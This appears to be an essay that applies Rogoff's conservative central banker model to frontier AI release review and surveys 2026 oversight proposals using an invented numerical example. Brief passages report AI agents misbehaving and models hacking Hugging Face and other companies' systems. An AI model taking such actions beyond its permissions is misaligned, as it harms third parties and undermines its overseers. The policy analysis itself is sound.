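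Here it is about 7. If shocks are twice as large, it falls to about 3.2, because the banker's stubbornness does more harm. *Optimal Commitment in an Open Economy* (Eijffinger and Schaling, 1995) calculates upper and lower bounds for the best degree of conservatism and finds that it rises with the natural rate of unemployment and the benefits of surprise inflation, so the appointee should be stricter when the temptation to inflate is stronger.

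In *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, Rogoff (2021) calls this trade-off between credibility and flexibility the central conclusion of the 1985 paper. Rogoff also recalls that referees doubted the whole approach because a government could revoke a central bank's independence whenever it liked, and answers that independence creates enough friction to matter. A government that appoints a strict banker will later want to interfere, because lower interest rates look attractive again once wages are fixed. The banker is useful because they refuse to cut rates at that point.

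### Contracts, targets and costly overrides

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, shows that a government can get the credibility without the poor response to shocks, at least in a one-period model, by tying the banker's rewards to actual inflation. The banker can have the same preferences as everyone else. In the example, the contract would charge the banker 4 for each percentage point of inflation. When people expect no inflation, the first small amount of surprise inflation reduces society's loss at a rate of 4 per point, so the charge exactly cancels the temptation to create it. Because the charge per point is constant, the banker still wants to offset half of every shock. Society's average loss falls to 4.50, the same as under the ideal rule. The result holds even if the banker has private information about the economy.

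*Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that the government can reach the same outcome without payments by giving the bank an inflation target equal to the socially best rate minus the bias. In the example, the government tells the bank to aim for prices to fall by 2 percent a year. The bank gives in to temptation and overshoots by 2 points, so inflation ends up at zero. In theory this works better than Rogoff's banker, though it would be awkward to explain to the public why the bank should have a target it is never supposed to hit.

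Despite these results, governments still have reason to appoint a conservative central banker, because they can't always design the contract or target correctly. Herrendorf and Lockwood give one reason for this in *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*. If wage-setters learn something about a shock before they sign wage contracts, the size of the inflation bias varies from one occasion to the next, and a central banker's contract written beforehand may not adjust to it. In their model, the government does best to appoint a conservative even when it can also use contracts and targets.

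Contracts are also rare in practice. In *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* (1995), Walsh found that New Zealand's arrangements came closest to a performance contract but had not yet really been tested. European reformers had concentrated on political independence and paid less attention to central banks' incentives.

Another remedy keeps the strict banker but lets the government step in. Rogoff credits this escape clause to Flood and Isard (1989) and Lohmann (1992). In Lohmann's version, the government can dismiss the banker but suffers a loss by doing so. The banker can ignore the government in normal times, when overruling the bank would hurt the government more than it helped. After an extreme shock, the government would gain by overruling the bank, so the banker gives way just enough to keep the job.

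If the banker's weight is 7 and people expect 0.29 percent inflation, the government would gain about 1.5 by overruling the bank when there is no shock and about 7.9 after a shock of 3 percentage points. With a penalty of 5 for overruling, the bank keeps most of its independence and the economy still gets help in a severe crisis. People will expect slightly more inflation because they know about the override, but such crises are rare. Rogoff thinks central banks should have used an escape clause quickly in the 2008 financial crisis, and that not doing so made the recession deeper and longer.

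### A caution weight for frontier AI

No published model seems to apply Rogoff's argument to decisions about frontier AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit comes closest in its treatment of time consistency, but it relies on a rule rather than on the preferences of the person in charge. A Lawfare article, which is closer in spirit, proposes that AI companies reform their internal governance on the model of independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve, so that people responsible for safety have some insulation from executives who want short-term gains. However, it does not discuss how much more cautious than everyone else those people should be.

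The numbers in this example are invented and serve only as an illustration. A catastrophe would cost society 1,000. A developer can do safety work that costs it 8 and cuts the chance of catastrophe after release from 5 percent to 1 percent, which reduces expected harm from 50 to 10. The developer earns 20 if it releases the model, and this counts as part of the model's benefit to society. After the developer has done or skipped the work, everyone learns whether that total benefit is 100, which has probability 0.8, or 15, which has probability 0.2. A reviewer who can see both the benefit and whether the developer did the work then decides whether to allow the release.

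The reviewer multiplies expected harm by a caution weight $c$ and releases the model if its benefit exceeds the result. A reviewer with a weight of 1 judges as society would. Below, "safe" means the developer did the work, although a safe model still carries a 1 percent risk. Every reviewer with a weight of at least 1 refuses an unsafe model with a benefit of 15.

| Caution weight | Unsafe model, benefit 100 | Safe model, benefit 100 | Safe model, benefit 15 | Developer does the work? | Society's expected gain |
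|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Release | Release | Release | No | 40 |
| Between 1.5 and 2 | Release | Release | Refuse | No | 40 |
| Between 2 and 10 | Refuse | Release | Refuse | Yes | 64 |
| Above 10 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | No | 0 |
| Binding rule: release only if the work is done | Refuse | Release | Release | Yes | 65 |

A reviewer with a weight of 1 will release the useful unsafe model, because 100 is more than 50. The developer foresees this. If it skips the work, it expects to earn $0.8 \times 20 = 16$. If it does the work, release is certain, but the developer keeps only $20 - 8 = 12$. So it skips the work, and society gets $0.8 \times (100 - 50) = 40$.

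If the weight is 5, the reviewer counts the unsafe model's expected harm as 250 and would refuse it. The developer would earn nothing by skipping the work and $16 - 8 = 8$ by doing it, so it doesn't build an unsafe model and the reviewer never has to refuse one. Society gets $0.8 \times (100 - 10) - 8 = 64$.

A perfect binding rule would give 65, which is 1 more than the cautious reviewer achieves. The gap arises because the reviewer is too cautious by society's standards. A safe model with a benefit of 15 and an expected harm of 10 is worth releasing, but a reviewer who gives harm a weight of 5 counts it as 50 and refuses. This forgoes a gain of 5 with probability 0.2, an expected loss of 1. The loss corresponds to the central banker's weak response to shocks.

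Slight caution achieves nothing here, unlike in monetary policy, where each small increase in the conservatism of Rogoff's banker reduces inflation a little. A reviewer with a weight of 1.9 still releases the useful unsafe model, so the developer skips the work and society still gets 40. A government that compromises by appointing somebody only mildly more cautious than the public might get none of the benefit. But a wide range of weights works, so the government doesn't have to find exactly the right person.

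### Finding the right reviewer, and the wrong developer

A government can't tell from a CV how much weight an appointee gives to caution. Beetsma and Jensen study this problem for central banks in *Inflation Targets and Contracts with Uncertain Central Banker Preferences*. They find that uncertainty about the banker's preferences makes policy respond less predictably to shocks, and that a contract then works better than an inflation target.

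In the AI example, the developer can be quite unsure how strict the reviewer is and still do the work. Suppose it doesn't know whether the reviewer's weight is 1 or 5. If it puts probability $q$ on the lenient reviewer, it expects $16q$ from skipping the work and $8 + 4q$ from doing it. It therefore does the work as long as $q$ is below two-thirds, which means the chance of a strict reviewer is above one in three. However, the developer learns more about the reviewer with every decision, so if the reviewer is lenient, the developer will eventually stop doing the work.

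Whoever makes the appointment could also choose a pessimist by mistake. Somebody who believes that every model is twice as dangerous as it is will make the same decisions as somebody with correct beliefs and a caution weight of 2, until new evidence arrives. Good evidence that models are safer than feared should make the pessimist more lenient, perhaps enough to bring the temptation back, while the person with the caution weight will continue to give catastrophe extra weight.

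The case for a cautious reviewer also depends on the developer. Some developers would do the safety work anyway, and with them a reviewer with a weight of 1 achieves 65 while a cautious one achieves 64. Since the cautious reviewer gains 24 when the threat is needed and loses 1 when it isn't, appointing one is worthwhile even if the chance that the developer would otherwise skip the work is only slightly above 4 percent.

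A more serious problem arises when the developer won't do the work even under threat of refusal. Suppose the work costs 18 instead of 8. Even if the developer did the work, a cautious reviewer would allow release only 80 percent of the time, so the developer would expect to earn 16, less than the work costs. It therefore does no work, the reviewer refuses its model, and society gets nothing, compared with 40 under the lenient reviewer. The binding rule does better than either reviewer. It guarantees release if the developer does the work, so the developer does it to earn 20, and society gets 55. If the probability that the work costs 18 is more than 37.5 percent, society does better with the lenient reviewer, who shares its preferences, than with the cautious one.

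This objection is more serious than the wasted gain of 1 because it applies whenever safety work is expensive or nobody knows how to do it.

A government might hope that building a reputation for refusing unsafe models would let it avoid appointing a cautious institution. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, show that reputation can partly replace a binding rule when the policymaker faces the public repeatedly. In their model, the results fall between those of discretion and those of the ideal rule, and are closer to discretion when the policymaker cares less about the future.

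Suppose developers do the work until they see a regulator release an unsafe model, then never do it again. A regulator with a weight of 1 that gives in once gains 50 now and loses $65 - 40 = 25$ on every later model. It will hold firm if it values each model at least two-thirds as much as the one before. That seems achievable for a regulator that expects a long series of similar models. It is harder if one model looks far more valuable than all the others, or if everyone expects the important decisions to be over within a few years.

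### Paying the reviewer for results

Walsh's contract removes the inflation bias and keeps the right response to shocks. Penalising the reviewer if a catastrophe occurs, the obvious equivalent for AI, is no better than a caution weight. A reviewer with society's preferences who would personally lose another 1,000 in a catastrophe treats it as a loss of 2,000, which is equivalent to a caution weight of 2. A larger penalty is equivalent to a larger weight. In either case the reviewer refuses the safe model with a benefit of 15, and society gets 64.

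A flat charge for every release does no better. It has to exceed 50 to stop the useful unsafe model, and a charge that high also stops the safe model that would bring a gain of 5. Only a charge for releasing models made without the safety work achieves 65. But somebody has to define that work and check that it was done, which is most of what a binding rule requires.

Caution weights have one advantage over such a charge, which is fixed and doesn't grow with the danger. Herrendorf and Lockwood found a similar advantage for conservative bankers. A reviewer charged 60 for each unsafe release will refuse the unsafe model with a benefit of 100, but will release one that is twice as useful and twice as risky, because its net benefit of 100 exceeds the charge. A reviewer with a caution weight of 3 will refuse both.

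### An override that rescues the wrong model

Lohmann's override looks like a natural way to recover the missing 1. The government would let the cautious reviewer decide, but could still release a model the reviewer had refused if it accepted some burden, such as a public vote, a delay or political embarrassment.

Overriding the reviewer to release the safe model with a benefit of 15 makes sense only if the override itself loses society less than 5, because society gains only 5 from that release. But society would gain 50 from releasing the useful unsafe model, so the government would use the same override for that too. The developer knows this and skips the safety work. If the override loses society 4, society ends up with $0.8 \times (50 - 4) = 36.8$, which is worse than having a lenient reviewer from the start. If the reviewer gives way to avoid the humiliation of being overridden, society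 gets 40.

Raising the cost of the override helps only once it passes 50. At a cost of 30, for example, the government still uses the override for the unsafe model but not for the safe one, and society gets only 16. Above 50, the government never uses it in this example, and society gets 64 again.

The override works better for central banks because the government gains most from it after extreme shocks, when society would also want the bank to be flexible. In the AI example, the government gains most exactly when the reviewer needs to stand firm. An override with a large penalty for using it could still be useful in a real emergency. If a pandemic raised the benefit of an unsafe model to 200, a reviewer with a weight of 5 would refuse it, and the government could gain 150 by overriding the refusal. Developers would not skip safety work in the hope of such an unlikely emergency.

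An override can also fail because many developers rely on it at once. Suppose overruling the reviewer requires a new law that costs 200 but covers every model awaiting a decision. Parliament would not pass it to gain 50 from one useful unsafe model, but would pass it to gain 250 from five. Each developer may then skip the safety work because it expects the others to skip it too. This resembles the flood plain, where a whole town would justify a dam that a single house might not.

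The government could limit the damage in two ways. It could override the reviewer's block only for models whose developers did the safety work. If the override cost 2, society would get 64.6. This again depends on somebody being able to verify the work, and on the government respecting the restriction. Or the government could keep only the power to stop a model that the reviewer has allowed. That would not weaken the threat to developers, and it would provide some protection if the reviewer became too friendly with them.

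### Where the comparison with money is weak

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that delegation to central banks works because the banks do not know too much more than their overseers. Statistical offices publish inflation figures every month, so legislators with staff economists can soon see whether a bank is meeting its target. They can also question its reasoning and replace its leaders. Overseers of an AI reviewer would have a much harder time doing this.

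Suppose a legislature wants to know from results alone whether its reviewer is releasing models with a 1 percent or a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. It would need 59 releases in a row without a catastrophe before it could reject the 5 percent figure at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Even if each model had only a 1 percent risk, there would be a 45 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in those 59 releases. Near misses and test results would provide earlier evidence, but somebody would have to interpret them.

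Too much caution is also hard to detect, because nobody finds out what a refused model would have done. When a central bank is too strict, economists can measure the job losses. A reviewer with a weight of 12, who refuses everything in the example, might look just like one with a weight of 5 who happened to receive a series of bad models.

A central bank can also correct its mistakes. If it sets interest rates too low this month, it can raise them next month, and the damage is limited to some extra inflation and perhaps a recession. A reviewer who releases a dangerous model may have no chance to correct the mistake. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over irreversible decisions is meaningful only if somebody can intervene before the consequences are fixed. A right to warn or to publish a critical report is not enough, and neither is a contract that punishes the reviewer afterwards,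 especially if the catastrophe destroys whatever the reviewer stood to lose.

In *Kenneth Rogoff warns that the quest for AI dominance is driving governments*, Rogoff (2026) makes a similar point about AI and irreversibility. He accepts that some regulations will prove too strict but says that governments can correct those, whereas they may be unable to undo the consequences of rushing. In the article, he calls for meaningful regulation and international cooperation but does not propose an AI version of the conservative central banker.

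Irreversibility is a good reason for caution, but not by itself a reason to appoint a reviewer more cautious than society. The 1,000 assigned to a catastrophe in the example should already reflect its permanence, and a reviewer with a weight of 1 counts that harm in full. The case for a higher weight depends on what developers do when they expect leniency. If they do safety work in response to the decision they expect, a reviewer who is too cautious by society's standards can leave society better off. Otherwise, the extra caution only blocks models that society would want.

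## Institutions that exist or are proposed, and what each may decide

No institution that examines frontier AI today combines the knowledge, the power to refuse and the extra caution of the reviewer in the example above. Most designs that companies, legislators and researchers proposed in 2026 leave out the extra caution and deal with more practical matters, such as who examines a model, who pays and what happens if the examiner objects.

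Some arrangements already exist. The American executive order of June 2026 invites developers to show the government any model that reaches a classified level of hacking ability. The National Security Agency sets this level, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, and the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for these models on 2 August 2026. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" here just means AI.

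Other designs are still proposals. OpenAI and Anthropic each outlined a federal law in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an agency that could block or reverse a release, like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. In July Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on Finra, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight. According to TechCentral, the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea within a day. In October Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed putting a supervisor with the power to stop work inside each developer.

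| Design | Who examines, and who pays | What starts an examination | What can follow | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Federal agencies, at public expense | The developer volunteers a model | Agencies look, and help choose the first outside users | There is no ruling to reverse |
| White House accord | An auditor that the company hires | The company's own arrangements | The auditor reports to a committee of the board | The company |
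| EU AI Office | The office or experts it appoints | Gaps in a developer's documents, or signs of a systemic risk | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, with fines for refusing | EU courts |
| OpenAI's blueprint | A federal testing centre | A planned release | An evaluation that cannot block the release | There is no ruling to reverse |
| Anthropic's framework | An evaluator that the developer engages | A risk report, at least every six months | An agency seeks fines or bans | Courts |
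| Hassabis's standards body | A body that developers fund | The developer shares a model before release | Advice at first, later a test that models must pass | Probably the government that oversees the body |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues' supervisor | A team inside the developer, paid from a pooled fund | Training, release or use of agents beyond a published limit | The supervisor stops it | Whoever hears the developer's appeal |

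### Examination without the power to refuse

Under OpenAI's blueprint, developers would have to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing centre, evaluate a frontier model before release, but CAISI couldn't block the release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviews the blueprint line by line and concludes that its other duties rely on liability for severe harm to give them consequences. A developer that ignored a bad evaluation and then caused a disaster would struggle to defend itself in court. But the blueprint states this liability only as a principle and leaves others to turn it into a workable standard. Even a good standard would deter too little where the harm is greatest, because a court can't collect more than the company owns.

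Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first voluntarily share models with the new body for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, all models would have to pass them to enter the American market, including foreign and open-weight models. TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, as objecting that a voluntary standard is only a suggestion. He argues that international standards bodies in finance worked because ignoring them carried real penalties. Finra has the same advantage, because American law requires most stockbrokers to belong to it.

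Hassabis expects developers to want the prestige of having a model worth testing. That prestige could well attract a developer that expects to pass, but it gives no reason to hold back a valuable model that has failed, which is when a binding rule is most needed. The proposal's effectiveness therefore depends almost entirely on its second stage, when passing becomes compulsory.

Anthropic's proposal has more force. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) would cover developers whose models take more than $10^{25}$ calculations to train and that either earn over 500 million dollars a year from AI or spend over a billion on research and development. An agency could act in four situations:

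- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrects the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

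The comparison with aviation is loose, because a new type of airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, while the framework doesn't require the agency's approval before a model is released. The developer publishes its test results when it releases the model, and the evaluator reviews the developer's general risk report, which comes out at least every six months. A ban may therefore come after the model has been earning money for some time.

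In the earlier example, a developer that does the safety work earns 20 from the model and pays 8 for the work, so it keeps 12. If it skips the work, it keeps whatever it earns before the ban. Skipping is therefore more profitable if the ban arrives after the developer has earned more than 60 percent of the revenue, which may not take long when newer models replace old ones within months. A fine above 8 would make skipping the work less profitable than doing it, however late the ban came.

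Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model and its source code. Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer reduce a serious risk, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that doesn't comply with a request risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A developer that earns most of its revenue from one model might lose less money by paying the fine than by recalling the model. The Act doesn't require approval before release, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the office generally can't stop a training run.

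According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, all three proposals before Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closest to aviation regulation, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator would presumably have to judge case by case what counts as dangerous and would face the temptation that Kydland and Prescott described. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, as long as Gan's entire full-speed scenario.

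### When the examination runs late

Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer may release its model if CAISI misses the deadline. Khan objects that the requirement then binds only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. The developer also benefits from a slow examination, and it controls much of the pace through how quickly it grants access and answers questions.

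If a developer needs approval first, as under the MONITOR Act, a slow regulator delays the model, and a shortage of staff can cause a pause that nobody decided on. This is the safer mistake if the model is dangerous, but it also gives the developer's allies a good reason to attack the regulator.

Under Anthropic's framework, it is a violation if the evaluator had too little time or access, so a developer can't benefit from obstructing the examination. The framework also suggests that temporary restrictions could apply before a court has ruled if catastrophe is imminent, but they would lapse after a set period if no court upheld them.

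The draft of the June executive order gave the government 90 days to examine a model, and the final version gives it at most 30, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump, praised the change because developers could now take part without delaying their releases. That is an advantage for a voluntary scheme, but it also means that developers' schedules determined how long the examiners get. At OpenAI, engineers with full access needed about two months after the first signs of their agents' misbehaviour to understand it.

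Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish how long a new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. The team would define the check before starting, so that nobody could shorten it later. The comparison is only a warning sign, because the length of a check doesn't establish its quality. They give more weight to "review debt", which builds up when a developer starts on the next model before anyone has resolved the problems found in the last one. They want each developer to announce in advance which checks it must finish before it takes the next step.

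### Stopping a model before it helps build the next one

Most of these designs concentrate on release. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) also covers training. It argued that AI was improving much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, and proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others and has since begun working with such evaluators, including METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI.

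Amodei gives bank supervision as a precedent. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the step but think the comparison leaves out what makes bank supervisors effective. A bank can't choose whether to pay its supervisor. A supervisor who finds a problem can question the bank, then warn it, then order it to freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator with a desk in the building and a right to publish can't do any of this. The supervisor Rosenbacke and colleagues propose could halt a training run above a stated amount of compute, the release of a model above a stated level of capability, or the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment.

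A developer could grant these powers by contract, without a new law. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members and suspended or expelled those that failed. But those banks needed the clearing house to do business, while a developer that would lose years of work by stopping could leave the contract, restructure or move the work abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that lasting supervision will need legislation. Even a regulator with legal powers may not use the strongest of them. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

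Amodei went further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but he wants legislation to include embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, in the form of a 60 to 90 day wait before a developer could use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait and that Anthropic now imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety work.

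This is one of the few proposals that deal with internal use, where a mistake can pass from one model to the next. It is simple to state and limits the burden in advance. But the length matters. Fourteen days would have been far too short for OpenAI's engineers to understand what their agents were doing, while 60 to 90 days might just have been enough. The AI Futures Project's example of a similar rule uses nine months. The exception for safety work has the same problem as compute floors, because someone has to tell safety work from capability work.

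### Who picks and pays the examiner

Under the White House accord, the companies decide when to pause or release their models. Each promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an independent external auditor and have a committee of independent directors oversee this work. On 3 December the White House announced dates for these steps, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form the team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and aim for the board committee to have met.

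The accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The companies will work out standards among themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that President Trump called the approach "self-policing". Its defenders can reply that it started within months, whereas a law might take years. The text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), also says that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the voluntary approach in many ways a positive step.

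A company that hires its own evaluator can look for a lenient one. Anthropic's framework calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the highest-rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. It also suggests paying evaluators from public money or a common fund. A common fund would stop one developer from punishing an evaluator by withholding its fee, but it wouldn't help much if all the developers wanted a more lenient evaluator. Hassabis's body has the same weakness, although independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government staff could do the assessments faster and more independently than a new private industry.

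An AI agency modeled on the FAA would need to avoid relying on developers to check their own systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that the FAA had largely allowed Boeing to check for itself. Two crashes killed 346 people. An AI agency would be under more pressure than the FAA to rely on developers, because they employ so many of the people who understand these systems.

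Critics also suspect the companies of writing rules that keep competitors out. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted this accusation on the day Anthropic published its framework. In November Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company quoted by Freedom Bunker, argued that rules suited to companies with many lawyers would let the leading developers shut out competitors. Anthropic's thresholds partly address this concern because they exempt small companies, and an evaluation costs little compared with a billion-dollar research budget. Khan makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's blueprint, which sets no threshold, so a startup could have to pay for audits and evaluations just as it reaches the frontier.

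Influence over the content of the rules seems the greater danger. Khan observes that a body that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the most about the technology, in this case the developers. Khan proposes ordinary administrative law as the remedy, under which an agency must publish a proposed change, take comments from anyone and give reasons for its decision. This is slow, but a developer that wants a weaker rule at least has to argue for it in public.

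### Protecting developers from the regulator

A government that can block releases can also use that power against companies it dislikes. When the June executive order came out, Londoño warned that letting officials help choose a model's first users could let them use the scheme against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware adds that this concern is real, because the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and Anthropic was suing over it.

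Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who would control it. This is unfair to Anthropic's June framework, which sets out several safeguards. The agency might have to persuade a court before any penalty took effect. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and it could act only on the four listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk.

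The last of these safeguards would prevent the agency from acting when its experts think a model is dangerous but a qualified evaluator, with enough time and access, disagrees. This would be true however cautious the agency's director was. In effect, the evaluator makes the decision, and under the basic version of the framework the developer engages the evaluator.

TechCentral points out that the body Hassabis proposes would leave the government's export-control powers intact, so an administration could still shut down a model that had passed every test, as it did with Anthropic's in June. Passing the tests would protect a model from shutdown only if Congress also limited those powers.

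### Caution without a cautious appointee

None of the company or congressional proposals calls for an official who cares more about catastrophe than the public does. But a law can have a similar effect by requiring an ordinary official to ignore some considerations. Under the fourth violation in Anthropic's framework, the agency would consider only the risk of catastrophe, without weighing it against the model's benefits.

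In the earlier example, suppose an agency must refuse any model whose expected harm exceeds 30, however useful it is. It refuses a model made without safety work, whose expected harm is 50, and allows one made with it, whose expected harm is 10. The developer does the work because it can then count on release, and society gets 65. This matches the binding rule and is slightly better than a reviewer with a caution weight of 5, who also refuses the safe model when its benefit is 15. The advantage over that reviewer is much larger if the work costs 18. The developer still does the work and society gets 55, whereas society gets nothing under the reviewer.

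A limit like this would block an unsafe model that could end a pandemic, even though society would gain from the release. Someone also has to make the estimate, as with the AI Futures Project's risk cap. An official who isn't allowed to consider the benefits of a popular model may still find reasons to put its expected harm just below the limit. The phrase in Anthropic's framework, "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", leaves even more room for this than a number would.

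It is therefore most important that the person who makes the estimate be hard to tempt. Embedded evaluators may already be somewhat hard to tempt, since people who choose to work for a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks probably worry about those risks more than most people do. But nobody has designed the arrangement to ensure that evaluators are hard to tempt.

### A name, a date, a number and a stop

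Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for distinguishing a working arrangement from a promising announcement. They ask for a named person who owns the decision, the date the arrangement takes effect, a number that others can check, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. A developer that has never stopped anything may say so, which they prefer to a description of its process. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have an interest in the answer, but anyone can easily apply the test.

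The accord includes dates, but it assigns responsibilities to teams and committees and sets no measurable target. It promises that companies will fix problems but doesn't provide for anyone to stop a model. The signatories could still add what is missing when they announce their auditors and controls. Anthropic's framework is better on paper, since each developer would have to identify the officer accountable for its safety plan, and the thresholds are numbers that outsiders could dispute. It isn't law, so we can't test whether it would stop a model. The AI Act has a date and a maximum fine, but it assigns the decision to an institution rather than a named person, and the Commission had held its powers for only four months in December 2026.

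The test gives an odd result for the Commerce Department's directive of June 2026. The stop clearly took effect, on a known date and under a named official, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. But there was no published number or criterion for when the department would order a stop, so developers could learn little about how to avoid the next one. The test also can't show whether a stop was wise. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the number of stops doesn't measure quality, because frequent stops may reflect either a vigilant supervisor or careless work earlier on. They would give more weight to how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them.

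Among developers, Anthropic has come closest to meeting the test. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models, although no safety incident forced the delay. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. The pause is concrete, but Anthropic alone will decide in January whether it has done enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues also ask whether a stop would hold if competitors carried on. Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, the last of them less than two weeks before Amodei announced the delay.

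## The case for leaving the decision with governments or developers

No rule required Anthropic's decision to postpone its next training run, and nobody outside the company had to approve it. Supporters of discretion want people to keep making such decisions case by case, though they disagree about whether an elected government or the developer should make them.

### Whose values count

Rogoff's banker makes society better off by society's own standards, which assumes that people agree on those standards. In the earlier example, the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, so an unsafe model with a 5 percent risk of catastrophe has an expected harm of 50, and a benefit of 100 justifies releasing it. A voter who puts the loss at 3,000 would calculate an expected harm of 150 and oppose the release, though she may agree about every test result with a voter who puts the loss at 1,000. Others, like the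 philosopher Nick Bostrom, think a long delay would itself lead to many deaths.

No expert can settle by measurement whether to pause or release a frontier model. An elected government can at least claim a mandate to choose, and voters can remove it if they dislike the choice, but they cannot remove a reviewer whom the government appointed for being more cautious than the public. Winter and Bullock add that powerful AI could upset the balance between the state and its citizens, so the public has to be able to see that the process is legitimate. They think it unacceptable to leave the decision solely to companies that put their shareholders first. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects to any safety regime that depends on which chief executive is in charge.

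The legitimacy argument is a good one against a cautious institution that nobody voted for. It is weaker against one that a legislature creates by statute and a later legislature can abolish, since voters can give a mandate for an arrangement as well as for a single decision. Unelected officials may also make the decision when it is left to government. The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports that Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, said in November 2026 that without a framework the public could trust, "535 legislators" might write a law that kills the industry. Those legislators are the members of Congress, who also have mandates. The legitimacy argument supports a vote in Congress much better than it supports a private request from a White House office.

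### What developers can claim

Developers know the most about their models and can act soonest. A company can withhold a model on the day it sees a worrying test result, without waiting for a hearing or a new law. Hatheway, who wants independent testing, reports that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power. A government that takes over the decision therefore has to rely on the companies it is judging for most of its expertise.

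Lawsuits and damaged reputations also make developers bear part of the loss if something goes wrong, but not all of it. Winter and Bullock doubt that a company would take as much care as society wants unless the law made it liable. They also think attempts to solve the problem through clever corporate structures have "failed spectacularly" so far.

Even the best-informed party can learn about a problem late. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, and that Anthropic then confirmed that its own models had broken into other companies' systems three times.

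Some officials want developers to use the discretion they already have. SBS News' *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것"* describes an October interview in which Michael compared AI companies that ask for stricter regulation to a drunk driver who wants somebody else to stop the car. The comparison fits poorly with support for developer discretion, because countries do not rely on drunk drivers to stop voluntarily.

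### Preparing to decide later

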